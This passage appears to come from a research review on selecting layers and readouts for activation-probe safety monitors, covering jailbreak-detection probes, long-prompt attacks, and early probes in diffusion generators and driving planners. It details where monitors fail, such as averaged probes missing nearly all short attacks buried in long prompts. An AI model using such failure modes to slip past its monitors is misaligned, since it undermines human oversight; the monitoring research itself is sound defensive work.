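where h_t¹ to h_t^L are the activations at layers 1 to L, joined into one long vector. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous chemical, biological or nuclear information, and used only people whose attempts were absent from the training data. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the probe that read every layer, and consistently more often against probes that read fewer.

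Extra layers also give the probe more weights, which might help wherever the layers are. Combining layers takes very little compute. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

| Monitor | Layers read | Basis for the choice | Tests of depth on new kinds of data |
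|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | 31 of 80 | Cross-validation on synthetic training data | Only layer 31 |
| Kramár and colleagues | The one halfway through | Fixed in advance | Only that layer |
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Branches before the last 1 to 16 layers | Probes worked well up to the end | No clear difference between branches |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | All | Comparison of different numbers of layers | More layers worked better |

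These results leave open whether the best single layer on the training data is also the best one on new data.

### Concepts that are readable at every depth

The choice of layer would hardly matter if concepts were equally readable everywhere. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, found something close to this for 175 concepts, including animals, emotions and weapons, in four language models. They gave each model one token at a time and recorded only whether each activation was positive or negative. An activation's score for a concept is

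score = ½ × (1 + |p − q|)

where p is the share of the concept's tokens for which the activation is positive, and q is the share for all other tokens. If an activation is positive for 90% of animal words and 20% of other words, it scores 0.85. The table shows the score of the best activation for each concept, averaged over the concepts:

| Depth | Gemma 3-4B | Qwen 3.5-4B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-32B |
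|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.854 |
| 25% | 0.889 | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.866 |
| 50% | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.880 | 0.869 |
| 75% | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.854 | 0.871 |
| 100% | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.849 | 0.866 |

Random sets of tokens rarely scored above 0.65. Each model's average varied by at most 0.056 across its layers, and the small peaks fell anywhere from 34% to 67% of the way through the layers.

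These concepts are unusually easy to read early, because "penguin" is an animal word in any context. The signs of the input vectors alone, before the first layer, gave an average AUC above 0.99 in every model. The flat curves are therefore weak evidence about concepts that depend on context, such as whether a chemistry question is part of a plan to hurt someone.

Depth mattered more when Nalagatla and colleagues searched for concepts without labels. They started from a token such as "France", collected the tokens with the most similar signs, and split them into groups, such as capital cities and neighbouring countries, whose members agreed on further signs. Using the same starting tokens at every layer, they found many concepts near the input, the fewest at 22 to 33% depth, and more again in later layers in all four models. All the known concepts were still detectable at 25% depth, so a layer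 can be good enough for monitoring a known concept but a poor place to look for unexpected ones.

They also used signs to screen whole prompts in eight models, reading the last token before the answer began. They defined the harmful category with a handful of words about weapons and violence. Within the first 12% of depth, this method separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99. Harmless prompts with violent wording, such as a request to "kill a runaway process", were harder to classify. By 19% depth, the AUC on these was 0.86 to 0.95 in seven of the models and 0.79 in the eighth.

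The answer to a question became readable much later, at 74 to 89% depth. For "the capital of France is", the closest tokens at 12% depth included "capital", "city" and "currency". By 38% they included London, Madrid and Paris, but Paris stood out only near 75%. A monitor for dangerous topics can therefore read much earlier layers than one that checks the answer a model is about to give.

A monitor can still be less accurate if it reads an early layer. On a standard set of toxic prompts, a count of signs fitted to labelled examples had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89 at 12 to 17% depth and 0.90 to 0.93 at its best layer. The model computes the later layers a moment afterwards anyway, so reading early is rarely worth the lower accuracy.

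### Whether data and readout matter more than the layer

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones too, because long training prompts made training 22 times as expensive. The long test prompts contained around a million tokens, mostly computer code, with the attack in one small part. All the probes in the table read the same layer:

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Overall error |
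|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The overall error covers all the test sets and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts. The plain average fails because a short attack hardly changes the mean of a million tokens. The windowed probe instead gives each group of ten neighbouring tokens a score and keeps the highest. For one set of attention weights (the probe has ten), the score of the window ending at token t is

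v̄_t = Σ αⱼvⱼ ÷ Σ αⱼ, summed over the ten tokens up to t

where vⱼ is the evidence of an attack at token j and αⱼ is the weight that the probe gives that token. Nine hundred thousand harmless tokens elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute this score, though they do give the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

Anthropic's earlier study also found that a probe that averaged its scores over every token did worse than the smallest separate classifier tested. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead used the highest value of a moving average, which gives equal weight to the current token's score and the previous moving average. This raised the probe's performance above that of the second-smallest classifier, with no change to the probe's training.

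A probe that monitors an answer as the model writes it must score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. An exchange that ends with instructions for a weapon may begin harmlessly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens and weighted each position's training error in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. A position with an averaged score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with −3, so training barely penalises the probe for giving a harmless opening a low score. Each change reduced the success rate of attacks, and both together reduced it most.

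Training a probe on examples of the kind of conversation it will monitor also helps. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe by adding only 32 such examples. When trained on synthetic data alone, the probe had not outperformed Llama-3.3-70B itself, prompted to classify the same conversations, but it did after they added more examples.

A bad layer can hurt a probe as much as a bad readout, as with the first-layer probe for StrategyQA in Gemma-7B, even though the average gain from choosing the best layer is small. Averaging a million tokens is an extreme case of a bad readout, so it doesn't show that the layer hardly matters. None of these monitor studies varied the layer, the readout and the data together, so we can't rank their importance in general. For a concept that is readable across many consecutive layers, I expect the choice among them to matter less than the data and the readout.

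### Reading a generator before it finishes

In a diffusion model, the best time to read a concept may come too late for stopping generation to save much computation. Probes on real images worked best at noise levels well below pure noise, but a monitor that stops bad images early has to work while the input is still mostly noise.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Probe*, predict the quality of a finished picture from the attention between the prompt and the image at step 5 of 25. For each word, the model's attention forms a map over the picture. If the map for "bird" is compact, the bird usually appears, but if it is scattered, the bird is often missing or distorted. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on these maps to predict the finished picture's score from ImageReward, a model of human preferences. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted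 and actual scores on 5,000 new prompts:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| FLUX | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Most of the improvement comes by step 5, and waiting beyond step 10 adds nothing. A user can choose among ten starting noises by running each for 5 steps and then generating only the most promising picture, which takes at most 75 steps instead of 250. Choosing this way raised SDXL's average ImageReward score from 0.71 to 0.82. The training and test prompts came from the same collection of captions, so the result doesn't show how well the predictor works on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

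The maps came from the last ten encoder blocks of SDXL and ten middle blocks of FLUX. Cui and colleagues chose intermediate blocks because the maps there have a visible layout, so the good results don't show that these are the best blocks to read.

Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, compared layers as well as steps in three planners that turn noise into a path for a car. For each scene, a planner starts 16 candidate paths, and a linear probe scores each one after the first denoising step. The planner then finishes only the highest-scoring candidate. With N candidates and T steps, this takes N + T − 1 runs of the denoiser instead of N × T, or 25 instead of 160 for the planner Alpamayo.

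With one camera, the chosen paths were on average 3.09 metres from the recorded car's path, compared with 3.76 metres for a random candidate. With four cameras, the distances were 1.72 and 1.98 metres. Linear probes on the starting noise alone did no better than a random choice, so the useful information became linearly readable during the first step.

Waiting for the last step gave no consistent benefit. It made the choice worse for Alpamayo with four cameras and better for ReCogDrive-IL, a planner that adds fresh noise at every step. When the researchers turned off the fresh noise, the advantage of waiting almost disappeared. Waiting may have helped because a probe can't predict noise that hasn't been added yet, but turning off the noise also changed the paths.

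In Alpamayo, deep layers consistently worked better than shallow ones, but the best layer changed from step to step, so Zhang and colleagues joined the activations from all 36 layers. Training on only 5% of the scenes reduced the improvement with one camera from 17.8% to 8.1%.

A path that scores well on this measure isn't necessarily safer. In simulated driving, choosing paths with the probe increased progress and reduced the share of runs in which the car left the road, but collisions rose slightly, from 13.3% to 13.7% of runs with one camera and from 4.0% to 4.7% with four. The probe had learned to predict how close a path was to a recorded one. A probe meant to prevent collisions should be trained and tested on collisions.

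### A procedure for choosing the layer

The evidence supports a procedure like this, though some steps have much more behind them than others:

1. Decide what the monitor has to detect and the latest point at which an alarm is still useful.
2. Choose a readout that works at the lengths of text the monitor will meet.
3. Train a probe at every layer, and in a diffusion model at several noise levels too.
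4. Compare the layers on held-out data of a different kind from the training data, at the false-alarm rate the monitor will have in use.
5. Choose the middle of a plateau over a narrow peak.
6. Compare that layer with a probe that reads all layers.
7. Test the final choice on data that played no part in the selection, and repeat the procedure when the model changes.

For example, a developer might get these AUCs for a 40-layer model:

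| Layer | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data as in training | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Different kind of data | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Layer 24 looks best on familiar data but does poorly on the new kind. Layers 12 to 20 are almost equally good on the new data, so layer 16 is a sensible choice.

There is good evidence that tests on familiar data can mislead, but most of it concerns the monitor's design rather than which layer it reads. Kramár and colleagues found that the plain attention probe was among the best on public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, yet it missed 88% of attacks in long prompts. In Anthropic's earlier study, classifiers with only a few retrained layers did as well on the new attacks as fully retrained ones that had much lower error on validation data.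 The main evidence about layers is that the best one often differs between datasets, as it did for detecting false answers in Llama-3.1-8B.

The false-alarm rate matters because a monitor with a good AUC can still perform poorly at the rate at which it is used. McKenzie and colleagues' probe had a higher AUC than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, fewer than the prompted model caught. A monitor that passes its alarms to a classifier that uses more compute can tolerate more false alarms, so its best layer might be different.

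None of these studies directly tested whether monitors work better on a plateau than at a peak. The argument for a plateau is that peaks move. Henry found a median shift of about 9 percentage points with new texts, which would be nearly four layers in a 40-layer model. In the example, a shift of that size would leave layer 16 on the plateau but could move the peak well away from layer 24.

Experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 directly support reading all layers, which is a good default for developers who can train on enough varied data. Reading a single layer is still useful when storing every layer's activations would be too expensive, or when someone wants to know where the signal comes from.

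Evidence from image generators supports repeating the sweep after a model update, since the best layer for matching parts of objects changed between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Developers have to retrain the probe after an update anyway, because its weights apply only to the activations of the model it was trained on. A single pass over the training examples provides the activations at every layer, and the probes are quick to train. McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on one graphics processor.
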